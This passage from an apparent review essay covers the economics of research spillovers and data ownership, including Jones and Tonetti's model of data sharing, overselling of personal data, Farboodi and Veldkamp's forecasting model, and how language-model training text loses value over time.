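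A better defence of lasting policy effects came from models in which a growing economy also develops more products. Researchers spread out over these products, so total research can rise without faster growth, but a subsidy that puts more researchers on each product still raises growth permanently. The chip evidence counts against these models because the number of researchers on a single product rose 18-fold. Herzer compared the two theories using long-run statistics on research and productivity, and also found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth. Earlier tests had statistical problems that could make research intensity, roughly the share of resources going to research, look more stable than it was.

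### How a market can do too much research

Slower growth from a given research effort does not by itself show whether the effort is too large or too small. Romer's case for a subsidy relied on the losses in his model all leading to too little research. They did so partly because new designs never displaced old ones. In Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), new designs do displace old ones. Each innovator earns monopoly profits until someone invents a better version and takes over those profits, a transfer economists call business stealing.

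Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year, and a rival develops a slightly better one, sells it at the same price and wins all the patients. The rival gains $100 million a year and the first company loses the same amount, so the only benefit to society is the improvement in treatment, worth, say, $10 million a year. If the research cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, the rival would make $50 million a year from it, but society would be $40 million a year worse off. If other researchers also learned something from the new drug that led to discoveries worth $60 million a year, society would be $20 million a year better off.

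Aghion and Howitt's model includes both effects, along with the gains to customers that innovators fail to charge for, so growth can be too fast or too slow. Firms in the model also do less research now if they expect a lot of research in the next period, because they expect creative destruction to end their profits sooner.

Duplicated effort, measured by λ, is another reason for too much research. If λ is one half, and 100 researchers find 10 ideas a year, 101 researchers find 10.05, so the additional researcher adds 0.05 ideas. But if everyone has the same chance of getting each patent, that researcher can expect about 0.1 patents, half of which would have gone to somebody else for the same discovery. A patent race therefore attracts people whose pay exceeds the value of what they add.

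*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1995) combined four forces in one model: spillovers to later research, gains to customers that innovators don't capture, creative destruction and duplication. When the parameters were set to match the American economy, the modeled market usually did too little research. The exceptions had both heavy duplication and a high interest rate. The result is a useful guide to plausible magnitudes, though no one had measured several of the parameters directly.

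### Weighing spillovers against business stealing

Business stealing and spillovers are hard to tell apart in company accounts, because the firms that could learn from a company's research are often also its competitors. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated them in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* by using the fact that some firms use similar technology but sell to different customers. A maker of car batteries may learn from a maker of hearing-aid batteries without losing any sales to it.

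They placed each American firm in a "technology space" according to how its patents were spread across several hundred classes, and in a "product space" according to its sales by industry. Technological closeness ranges from 0 for two firms with no patent classes in common to 1 for two whose patents are spread identically. A firm that patents only in batteries and one that divides its patents equally between batteries and motors have a closeness of about 0.71. For each firm, they then added up all other firms' accumulated R&D twice, weighting it first by technological closeness and then by product closeness. A firm's productivity and stock-market value should rise when its technological neighbours do more research, and its value should fall when its product rivals do more.

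A boom in some field could raise research and share prices together without any spillover, so the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the cost of research for reasons outside the firm. It found that technology spillovers were much larger than business stealing. An additional $100 of R&D raised output across the economy by about $55 a year, while the firm that paid for it gained about $21, including sales taken from rivals. Smaller firms had lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn.

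*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the exercise with data on 1,985 firms up to 2015, nearly three times as many firms as before. It estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, so the ratio between them had risen from about 3 to about 4. Spillovers seemed strongest during the boom of 1995 to 2004. The evidence of business stealing was also clearer. Research by a firm's product rivals reduced the firm's own patenting, an effect the original study had not found. It was also associated with higher research spending by the firm relative to its sales, as one would expect if firms race each other.

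Some of the new estimates are fragile. When Lucking and colleagues used only variation from tax incentives, the effect of spillovers on stock-market value fell by two thirds. The effect on productivity, which matters more for the social return, hardly changed. The sample also consists of listed companies that patent, and patenting makes an invention public. There is no reason to expect spillovers of the same size from data that a company keeps unpublished on its own servers.

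In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps. In his model, innovators first take a fraction of the cost savings as profit, then gradually lose it to imitators. Using data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators start with about 7% of the savings and that these profits shrink by around 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2% of its total value.

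Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture 2.2 percent of an innovation's value is far below the quarter or so that the R&D studies imply, mainly because he counts gains that reach customers through lower prices for decades afterwards. The low share is also weaker evidence of underinvestment than it looks, because low capture causes underinvestment only when it stops someone from doing a project worth its cost. At 2.2 percent, an innovation worth $10 billion still earns its inventor $220 million, which is more than enough to justify research that cost $100 million.

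In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers estimated the return to research from economy-wide growth rather than by tracing individual spillovers. They asked what would happen if the whole economy stopped doing research for a year. If research causes all productivity growth, income would be about 1.8% lower in every later year. At an interest rate of 5%, those losses are together worth 36% of one year's income, while a year of R&D costs about 2.7%, so the benefit is about 13 times the cost. Because the calculation uses total growth, it already accounts for business stealing and duplicated research. After allowing for slow adoption and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use, Jones and Summers found it hard to get a return below $4 for every dollar spent. Counting health gains and benefits to other countries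 could raise it above $20.

The permanent loss in the basic version fits Romer's equation better than Charles Jones's. If φ is below 1, researchers catch up more easily after a pause. With φ at −2, the gap would close at 5.4% a year (three times the growth rate), and the benefit would be about 6.4 times the cost. That figure is an average over all research. If λ is one half, an additional dollar brings half the average benefit, or about $3.20. This return still supports more research, but it is a quarter of the original estimate, and it would be lower still if growth had causes other than measured R&D.

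### What an estimate of underprovision needs

All of these studies concern research in general, and a particular nonrival good can be overprovided instead. Suppose a laboratory can commission a dataset for $10 million and expects to earn $12 million from it. If $7 million of that is revenue taken from rival laboratories, and other people gain $3 million without paying, the dataset is worth only $8 million to society. The laboratory will still commission it, even though it costs more than it is worth to society.

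To tell which of the two applies, an economist needs to know how much one more dataset would be worth to everyone who would use it. This value can be far below the average value of existing datasets. The maker's revenue is not enough to establish it, because some of that revenue may have been taken from competitors. The economist also needs to know whether another firm would have produced much the same dataset, and whether having this one makes the next cheaper or more expensive to produce. Finally, the economist needs to check whether paying more would lead people to make more data, which is doubtful when the data is a by-product.

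Secrecy makes duplication especially likely. If five laboratories each spend $10 million on nearly identical private datasets, they spend $50 million on data that one of them could have produced for $10 million and shared. Total spending on data would then be too high, even though smaller firms that could not afford $10 million would have no such dataset.

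## Data enters growth theory, 2018–2022

In 2018, Jones and Tonetti presented a growth model in which many firms can use the same data, and they published it in 2020. They asked how much income an economy loses when firms keep data to themselves, and whether a different owner would share it more widely.

### Data as an input, ideas as instructions

Jones and Tonetti define information as any good that consists entirely of ones and zeros. Some information is a set of instructions for making something, which Romer called an idea, and the rest is data. Jones and Tonetti write, "An idea is a production function whereas data is a factor of production."

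A developer can use a million photographs, each labelled with its main subject, such as a cat or a building, to set the parameters of an image-recognition program. The finished program is a set of instructions for turning a photograph into a label, while the labelled photographs are data and contain no instructions for making anything. For a self-driving car, the data consists of sensor readings and a record of what expert drivers did. The idea is the rule, estimated from this data, that predicts what an expert would do next.

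Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, point out that nonrivalry matters for both the trained program and the data used to train it. A thousand hospitals can run the same program, and a thousand developers can train their own programs on the same scans. In Romer's model, each machine maker works from a single design, whereas with data, every firm can use all the other firms' data at once.

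The line between data and ideas is harder to draw for text, where it depends on how people use the text. A web crawl contains recipes, software and mathematical proofs, all of which are instructions and therefore ideas in Romer's sense. A cook uses a recipe as an idea, while a developer training a language model uses the same page as data.

Jones and Tonetti also expect data to spread less than ideas do. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who opens it. Data may therefore stay inside one firm or country, even though ideas eventually cross borders. A country with a large population or a government that cares little about privacy could then have an advantage in industries that depend on data.

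### From one firm's data to a shared pool

The model has N firms, each making its own version of a product, as Tesla, Uber and Waymo do with self-driving cars. A firm with L_i workers and D_i units of data produces

Y_i = D_i^η × L_i

where η is again the data elasticity. Every unit that a firm sells adds one unit of data. Let x be the fraction of its own data that a firm uses, x̃ the fraction of every other firm's data that it can use, and α the weight on its own data relative to everyone else's. If all firms are alike, each has

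D_i = [αx + (1−α)x̃N] × Y_i

Sales and data reinforce each other. If a firm's output rises by 1%, so does its data. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred η of 0.06, the extra data raises output by another 0.06%, which produces more data, and so on. The total increase in output is 1/(1−η)%, or about 1.064%. If η were 1 or more, this loop would make the economy infinitely rich, so they rule out those values.

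Suppose there are 100 firms and α is one half. If each firm uses all of its own data and none of anyone else's, the bracket in the formula equals 0.5. If they all share everything, it equals 50.5, or 101 times as much. Each firm then produces about 34% more with the same workers (101 raised to the power 0.064 is 1.34). That gain is modest for a hundredfold increase in data, but sharing requires only copying the data and accepting any loss of privacy.

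Consumers also gain from having more products to choose from. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily they switch between products. The lower it is, the more they value each new one. Founding a firm takes a fixed number of workers, so in the long run the number of firms rises in proportion to the population. As a result, income per person is proportional to the population raised to the power

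1/(σ−1) + η/(1−η)

The σ term comes from product variety and would exist even without data. The η term comes from firms' access to each other's data. With σ at 4 and η at 0.06, the terms are 0.333 and 0.064. An economy with twice as many people is then 32% richer per person if firms share data, and 26% richer if they don't.

The data term in this result comes entirely from many firms using the same data, not from increasing returns inside the firm. In their online appendix, Jones and Tonetti get the same term in a version of the model where doubling a firm's workers and data only doubles its output.

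### Why sharing can raise long-run growth

Long-run growth in the model equals this exponent times the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 2% a year, income per person grows by 0.79% a year with sharing and by 0.67% without it. Sharing raises the growth rate because it raises the exponent, whereas most policies, such as a subsidy for new firms, change only the level of income. As the economy grows, the number of firms rises but each firm employs no more people, so a firm gets more data only if it can also learn from other firms' customers.

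The growth effect therefore depends on how sharing expands with the economy. If every firm sold its data to ten others, each would still have a fixed amount to learn from, and growth would stay at 0.67%. If every firm sold to a quarter of all firms, growth would be 0.79%. Selling to all firms instead of a quarter would raise income once but would not change growth further.

The difference in growth is also small, and would make people about 5% richer after 35 years. It disappears if the population stops growing, because growth is then zero with or without sharing. Jones and Tonetti therefore describe their results as "almost entirely" level effects, although their 2018 abstract gave faster growth more prominence.

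A lasting growth effect also requires additional data to keep raising output, however much data already exists. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp had proposed a model in which the returns to data have an upper limit. Jones and Tonetti suspect that sharing data would still produce one-time gains under such a limit. But sharing could not keep incomes growing faster once additional data stopped raising productivity.

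### Data that nobody set out to make

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that data is only a by-product of consumption, which fits driving records better than most training data. Under this assumption, changing who owns data mainly affects who uses it and only indirectly affects how much exists. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that firms also produce data deliberately. Tesla gathers it while its customers drive, but Waymo set up artificial towns for test drives. In slides for a March 2020 talk, Jones and Tonetti listed a weaker incentive to create data as one drawback of forced sharing, but their model leaves this effect out.

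Property rights can affect the supply of data even when people don't produce it for sale. Patients take genetic tests for medical reasons, but Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, whose work Jones and Tonetti cite, found that testing spreads faster where patients control who else sees the results.

The other assumption is that data becomes worthless after one period, which simplifies the mathematics because there is no growing stock to track. This describes web text poorly, since developers still train new models on pages that are many years old. Longer-lasting data would not change the long-run growth rate, because a stock that loses a fixed percentage each year eventually grows as fast as the yearly additions to it. But it would give established firms years of records that a new firm could not match, a competitive advantage the model leaves out.

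### Four rules for the same data

Jones and Tonetti compare four arrangements: a planner like the one in Romer's model decides how firms use data, consumers own the data about their purchases, firms own it, or firms own it but the government forbids them to sell it. Consumers dislike having their data used, and the harm to them rises with the square of the fraction shared. Jones and Tonetti set the size of this harm so that sharing all their data with every firm would be as bad for consumers as losing 10% of their consumption.

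The 2019 working paper has these results:

| Arrangement | Own customers' data a firm uses | Data shared with other firms | Consumption per person | Growth | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 45.3 | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 44.7 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Sales banned | 100% | 0% | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

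A welfare figure of 0.925 means people are as well off as they would be if they had 7.5% less consumption than under the planner. The formulas in the published article's online appendix give the same 56% and 49% for these parameters. The March 2020 slides give different results, with 66%, 59% and 16% of data shared and welfare of 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are somewhat larger. The growth rates on those slides imply a data elasticity of about 0.08 and a σ of 5.

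The planner's choice balances output against privacy. Sharing 1% more data raises consumption by η/(1−η) percent, or about 0.064%. When firms already share 56%, the loss of privacy from another 1% is worth just as much, so the planner stops there. With κ̃ (kappa) for the weight on privacy, which is 0.2 in the example, the general formula is

x̃ = √( η / ((1−η) × κ̃) )

Consumers weigh the same things but sell their data for less than it is worth to society. A firm with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so it gains only (σ−1)/σ, or three quarters, of the value of what additional data would let it produce, and it bids less for data as a result. The lower price for data multiplies the fraction shared by √0.75, reducing it from 56% to 49%. The appendix derives subsidies that would correct this underpricing and the remaining distortion in the number of firms. With the working paper's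 parameters, the subsidies are about 31% of firms' revenue and 7% of the cost of founding a firm.

Sellers in the model go through an intermediary that bundles data from all firms. This market cannot be perfectly competitive, because anyone who could buy and sell at the going price would buy one copy and resell it without limit. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume a single intermediary, and the threat of new entrants keeps it from making a profit. If it buys a dataset for $100 and sells it to 100 firms, each firm pays $1.

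### Why firms hoard

Firms that own the data ignore their customers' privacy and use all the data themselves. They share little of it with other firms because they fear creative destruction, in which a newcomer takes over their business. In the example, a firm that shared all its data would face a 20% chance of this each year. The chance would be 6.4% if it shared 56% of its data, as the planner would choose, and 0.3% if it shared 13%, as firms choose. Firms sell data until the additional revenue no longer makes up for the added risk.

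When a firm is replaced, its shareholders lose heavily, but for everyone else only the product's owner changes, since the product stays on the market. In Aghion and Howitt's model, such business stealing could lead to too much research. Here the incumbent holds the data, and its attempt to avoid being replaced leaves the data underused.

How much data firms hoard depends on how much sharing it raises their risk of being displaced, which Jones and Tonetti assumed rather than estimated. If sharing raised that risk less, firms might happen to share the right amount, and if it barely raised the risk, they would share too much. With η set at 0.06, Jones and Tonetti tried many combinations of this risk and how much consumers mind losing privacy. Consumer ownership led to 5.5% higher welfare on average than firm ownership, and in the few cases where firm ownership did better, the difference was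 at most 0.2%.

Firms can also pool data by merging instead of selling it to a rival. Two hospitals that merge can train diagnostic software on both groups of patients. Every firm in the model has the same reason to merge, until one firm runs the whole economy. Credit bureaus, which Jones and Tonetti mention as an old example of broad use, let lenders pool borrowers' records without merging.

### Why bargaining does not settle it

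Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely, an asset ends up in the same use whoever owns it first, so it may seem odd that the first owner of data matters. A car maker worried about new competitors could offer to buy exclusive rights to its customers' driving records. At the right price each customer would sell, and the records would be as closely held as if the firm had owned them from the start.

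Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody would keep such a promise. They also assume that firms cannot commit to not using the data they hold. These commitment problems do not arise with a rival good such as an apple, because only one buyer can eat it.

Their argument therefore supports consumer ownership without exclusive contracts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that buyers of training data pay extra for exclusive access. Where courts enforce exclusive contracts, giving data rights to contributors would bring them some of the money, but other firms would still be unable to use the data.

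### How important data is in the model

Jones and Tonetti chose η by asking what share of the economy's output goes to data. In the model, when consumers own data, this share is

η/(1−η) × (σ−1)/σ

They describe 5% as "a casual guess" and 10% as a solid upper bound. With σ at 4, these correspond to η values of 0.0625 and 0.118. They settle on 0.06 and also try 0.03 and 0.12. Five percent of American output in 2019 was more than $1 trillion, while a large supplier of training data such as Mercor takes in hundreds of millions. But the estimate includes the value of data that firms collect and use themselves, which isn't recorded as spending.

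Jones and Tonetti also looked at how fast image-recognition error falls as developers add images. In five sets of results, mostly from experiments at Google with 10 million to 300 million images, the error was roughly proportional to the number of images raised to the power −β. The estimates of β ranged from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. They write that doubling the data therefore cuts the error by 5.9%, but an exponent of 0.082 implies a cut of 5.5%. Their figure is close to the increase in error from halving the data. With that exponent, halving the error would take about 4,700 times as many images.

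These results support the shape of the production function, in which each doubling of data gives the same percentage improvement, but they cannot determine η. A program that makes half as many mistakes might be twice as valuable, or might be worthless until its error rate falls below some threshold. Jones and Tonetti therefore relied on the share of output. Later work on language models fitted similar curves to much larger amounts of text.

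The estimate for a ban on sales depends even more on the assumption that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. Consumption halves under a ban, nearly all of it because firms can't pool their data. The planner's economy has about 100,000 firms, and each can learn from all of them. If each could learn from only 100, the same formula implies that sharing would raise output by about 30% instead of doubling it. Jones and Tonetti warn that their example is not calibrated to the American economy, and suggest that the model may better fit a single industry, such as radiology.

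*Is data nonrivalrous*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, objects that much data is useful only to the firm that collected it. It cites interviews in which Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to compete with Facebook. Nicholas and Weinberg concluded that there was too little data to rebuild Facebook and that it was too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. During the bankruptcy of the casino company Caesars Entertainment, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but according to an official report, the programme would probably be hard to sell because another casino would struggle to absorb the data.

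The model still works mathematically if firms learn nothing from each other, although the critique also claims otherwise. This case is equivalent to a ban on data sales, where the data term drops out of the exponent. But the critique's practical objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.396. Jones and Tonetti themselves cite a study of Amazon in which sales forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but hardly at all with data on more products in the same category. General training text is less specific, as shown by the number of laboratories that use Common Crawl.

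### When people sell too much

In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers sell slightly too little of their data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) concludes that people sell too much personal data. Jones and Tonetti assume that selling a person's data affects only that person's privacy, while Acemoglu and colleagues allow it to reveal information about other people too.

Their central concept is leaked information, which is how much a platform's error in predicting a person falls when it acquires data. Suppose a platform gains $10 from knowing everything about a user. Anna values her privacy at $5 and Ben values his at $20. If their data were unrelated, Anna would sell and Ben would not, which is the best outcome for the three combined.

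Now suppose Anna and Ben are similar, with a correlation of 0.9 between their data. Each person's data then reveals 81% of the information about the other (the square of 0.9). If Ben expects Anna to sell, he has only the remaining 19% to protect and will accept $3.80 for it. Anna will accept $0.95 if she expects Ben to sell. The platform pays $4.75 for information worth $20 to it, while Anna and Ben lose privacy worth $25. Together, the three are $5 worse off than if nobody had sold.

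A low price alone does not show that people sell too much data. If Ben valued his privacy at $8, the price would be even lower, but the data's $20 value to the platform would exceed the $13 of lost privacy. The sale would be efficient, even though both users would lose and the platform would gain more than the total net benefit. Overselling requires that some people value their privacy more than the buyer values the information, and that others who resemble them are willing to sell. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the market works well if everyone is alike and values privacy either little or very highly.

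Economists have often taken people's readiness to hand over data as evidence that they care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues offer another explanation, that people see no point in protecting information others have already revealed. This bears on Jones and Tonetti's choice of privacy cost, for which they cite an experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker. Most of the MIT students in it were willing to share the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Jones and Tonetti saw this as a sign that people set aside privacy concerns for small rewards, and set a higher cost to be cautious. But the students were giving away their friends' data, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much they valued their own.

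Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person could solve it, but no government could realistically administer one. A uniform tax helps only under some conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary transform the data before the platform receives it, so that Anna's data no longer helps to predict Ben. Anonymisation would hide who Anna is, but the platform could still use her data to learn about people like her.

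*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies an intermediary that buys data on consumers' preferences and resells it to the firms and consumers in a product market. One consumer's data helps predict what others will do, which can lower what the intermediary has to pay. In the model, the intermediary profits most by keeping consumers' identities private while giving firms precise information about market demand. An intermediary may therefore protect consumers' identities out of self-interest and still pay too little for their data.

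### Where each result applies

The leak in Anna and Ben's case can be added to Jones and Tonetti's formula for consumer ownership. Market power makes consumers sell as if data were worth a quarter less than it is. If they also ignored a quarter of the privacy harm because it fell on other people, the two errors would cancel and they would share the planner's 56%. If they counted only 19% of the harm, they would sell all their data. Welfare would then be about 97% of the optimum, still above the 92.5% under firm ownership. But the calculation assumes that everyone values privacy equally, and the worst overselling involves people such as Ben who have much more to lose than average.

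Hoarding is more likely than overselling when data is useful to many firms, reveals little about identifiable people, and belongs to a firm that fears competitors, as with records of how cars handle icy roads. Overselling is more likely when the buyer profits from predicting individuals' behavior and the data describes people other than the seller, as contact lists and genetic tests do.

A firm can overuse a dataset and also share too little of it. In Jones and Tonetti's example, firm owners use all of their customers' data themselves, although the social planner would have them use 56%, and they share only 13% with others. A chatbot company could similarly pay too little for its users' conversations, including what they write about friends and relatives, while researchers who could make good use of a safely anonymised version get nothing.

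Training data that developers commission fits neither account well. If ten chemists have already written answers to a set of exam questions, an eleventh can charge very little for another set. Unlike Anna and Ben's data, the new answers reveal nobody's secrets, and their price is low because the developer has little use for them. Nobody can hoard the first set of answers before a chemist has written it. Whether a developer will pay for that work depends on what the answers cost and how much of their value the developer can keep, but both models assume the data already exists.

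## Data as forecasting, with diminishing returns and depreciation, 2019–2026

Jones and Tonetti assumed that data becomes worthless after one period, and that until then every doubling of it raises output by the same percentage. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2021) rejected both assumptions in *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, which grew out of a five-equation sketch they had published with two colleagues in 2019. In their model, data goes out of date gradually over several years, and additional data helps a firm less the more it already has. Interviewed for Columbia Business School's *How Will the Data Economy Grow?* (2020), Veldkamp framed their question as "is data like ideas or is it more like capital?" They asked whether accumulating data can sustain growth without better technology, as Solow had asked about machines in 1956. They concluded that it cannot, even though data is nonrival.

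### Knowledge as the precision of a forecast

The June 2026 version of Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* defines data as information that a firm gets from its transactions and uses to predict something. For example, a car maker has to decide how many of next year's cars to paint blue. The best number depends on buyers' tastes, which drift over time, and on chance events that nobody can foresee. The further the firm's choice is from the best number, the less its cars suit buyers, and their quality falls with the square of the error.

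Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's stock of knowledge, Ω (omega), by the precision of its forecast, which is one divided by the expected squared error. If the firm's forecast of tastes has an expected squared error of 0.5, Ω is 2. Each independent observation of the same quality adds the same amount to Ω. With a simple version of their quality function, expected quality is

quality = Ā − 1/Ω − u

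where Ā is the quality of a perfect choice and u is the squared error that comes from chance events. Let Ā be 10 and u be 1. A stock of 1 gives a quality of 8, and a stock of 2 gives 8.5. A stock of 10 gives 8.9, and a stock of 100 gives 8.99. The first doubling adds 0.5, but a doubling from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005.

### Increasing returns while data is scarce

A firm in this model collects data in proportion to the goods it produces. Better forecasts improve the goods and raise the profit on each one, so the firm produces more and collects more data. While data is scarce, this feedback can outweigh the diminishing returns to forecasting. In that case, a new firm grows slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off once its old data loses value as fast as new data arrives. This S-shaped path requires, among other things, high prices and low costs of adapting to data use. With other parameter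 values, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback from the start.

This feedback puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A firm without data may make goods so poor that it has to sell them at a loss, and Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that such a firm cannot make a profit without first losing money. The losses are an investment, because each sale brings in data. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became highly profitable. When a whole economy starts with little data, good products are scarce and expensive, which encourages every firm to produce. A single latecomer has a harder time, because it has to sell at prices set by rivals that already forecast well.

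Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) estimated both halves of this loop for listed American firms in *The Missing Value of Data*. When a firm's gross profit was 1% higher, its squared forecast errors were about 0.43% smaller the next year. But errors that were 1% smaller were associated with only 0.011% more gross profit. A 1% rise in profit therefore improves forecasts enough to raise profit by only about another 0.005%, far too little to sustain accelerating growth. This is weak evidence about start-ups, since most listed firms are probably past the stage at which Farboodi and Veldkamp expect the loop to be strong.

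### Two limits on growth from data

Data alone could sustain growth only if a perfect forecast made output infinite and data could predict the future completely. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. A society that knew exactly what would happen next year could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced next year, which is a finite amount. Some events are also random, so some forecast error remains however much data firms collect. In the car maker's case, random events keep quality below 9, and it could not exceed 10 even without them.

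Sharing data brings firms closer to the ceiling but does not raise it, so Jones and Tonetti's finding that sharing speeds up long-run growth would not hold in this model. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that unlimited data would have raised US output by almost 30% in 2003. By 2018 the possible gain was 12%, because firms had already become better at forecasting. These figures come from companies' sales forecasts and concern ordinary business decisions, so they are little help in judging what an AI model could do with more text.

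The conclusion changes if firms use data for research. In section 4.3 of the paper, a good forecast helps a firm choose which improvement to attempt, and the firm keeps every improvement it makes:

quality this year = quality last year + improvement

Suppose the largest possible improvement is 3 units, and chance errors reduce it by 1. A firm with a data stock of 1 gains about 1 unit a year, and a firm with unlimited data gains about 2. Quality can rise without limit, even though the yearly gain is still capped. But a gain of 2 units is 20% of a quality of 10 and only 2% of a quality of 100, so the growth rate still declines. As Farboodi and Veldkamp note, steady percentage growth requires each improvement to be proportional to the quality already reached. Romer made the same assumption about designs, and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find counts against it for data too.

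Veldkamp told an interviewer in 2020 that human creativity has no limit, but that AI can improve decisions only so far. This contrast holds for software that forecasts demand. But a developer who trains a model on proofs or chemical experiments may want it to produce new ideas, and that use of data falls under the exception.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a very different result in *Data-Driven Automation*, where data trains AI systems to perform particular tasks and the productivity of machines rises without limit as data accumulates. If people also invest in more machines, output becomes infinite within a finite time. The model assumes that productivity is roughly one divided by the AI system's error, an assumption they call "substantial". Productivity therefore rises without limit as the error approaches zero, which the earlier model rules out. If the error could not fall below 0.1,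 productivity could not rise above 10. The economy could then keep growing by adding machines, but output would not become infinite within a finite time.

### How a precise forecast goes out of date

The car maker's knowledge of this year's tastes is less useful for predicting next year's. Let ρ (rho) measure how much of this year's deviation from average tastes carries over to the next year, and let s² be the variance of the new, random change. A forecast of this year's tastes has an expected squared error of 1/Ω. If the firm uses the same information to forecast next year's tastes, the expected squared error is ρ²/Ω + s². Before any new data arrives, next year's stock of knowledge is therefore

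1 / (ρ²/Ω + s²)

With ρ at 1 and s² at 0.1, this gives:

| Stock this year | Squared error this year | Squared error next year | Stock next year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 91% |

The change in tastes adds 0.1 to the squared error in every row, which is a small increase for a firm with a vague forecast but a large one for a firm with a precise forecast. Even an infinite stock of data would shrink to 10 within a year. To maintain a stock of 10, a firm needs 5 units of new data a year, while maintaining a stock of 100 takes about 91. Diminishing returns therefore come from ageing as well as from the shrinking gains from a better forecast.

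If ρ is 1 and s² is 0, the target doesn't move and the stock of data doesn't depreciate. Accountants usually write off an asset at a fixed rate, which misses these differences. Farboodi and Veldkamp give the accounting rate for data as 30% a year in one section and 6.6% in another. They expect data on people's locations or tastes to last much longer than data on stock-market orders.

### Which training data ages

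Language models offer a way to measure ageing directly. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 100 megabytes of text from the discussion site Reddit. They tested how well it predicted words in later discussions, then worked out how much text from the later period would have trained an equally good model. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old text had lost half its value. The half-lives they estimated differ greatly by topic:

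| Reddit topic | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Food | 14 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8 |
| Music | 6 |
| Politics | 5 |
| World news | 3 |

The 169-year figure for history is an extrapolation, since Reddit dates only from 2005. It means that the text showed almost no ageing. Text can also age unevenly. Political discussions from October 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, before the next US presidential election.

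These half-lives don't carry over directly to today's models. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) show that larger datasets lose a larger share of their value. They also prove that even an unlimited amount of old data can be worth no more than a limited amount of current data, much as an infinite stock shrinks to 10 in the example above. Developers now train large models on trillions of tokens, far more than the 100 megabytes of text in the Reddit experiment, and this suggests that their data loses value faster. But large models also learn grammar, arithmetic and other things that barely change.

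More recent work confirms that the web text used for large models ages. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three collections derived from Common Crawl and found that their topics, vocabulary and grammar drift over the years. Models did steadily worse as the time gap between training text and test text widened. They did worse when trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the reverse, probably because later writers can discuss earlier events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that larger models also degrade on later text, and Luu and colleagues, who found that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

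*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) estimates that in rapidly changing fields, fewer than half of the facts a model has learned are still valid after six months. Text can remain useful after its facts go out of date. A model may still learn how governments work and how journalists write from an article about last year's cabinet, even if every minister has since resigned. But outdated text can also do harm. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes tests in which eight language models often gave obsolete answers to medical questions because older studies dominated their training data. Adding more old studies would make such answers more common.

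Code libraries combine both kinds of content. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested whether documentation from October 2025 still answered 203 technical questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It answered all but one, although many functions had moved to competing toolkits. Programmers' tasks therefore seem to change more slowly than the location of the functions they use. A model trained on old documentation may give the right method under an obsolete name.

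Old books hardly lose value as data if the purpose is to learn about the period they come from. *Wieszcz-XIX* trained language models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and newer text would have defeated the purpose. Proofs should be even more durable, since a correct proof remains correct. They can still lose their value to developers once models can solve all the problems in them, but that loss comes from diminishing returns rather than from changes in the world.

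This distinction helps explain why Farboodi assumes in one model that data ages and in another that it "does not depreciate". Farboodi and colleagues reason that a task stays the same, so an AI system that has learned it can always do it. This is plausible for stitching a wound but not for preparing a tax return, which changes with the law.

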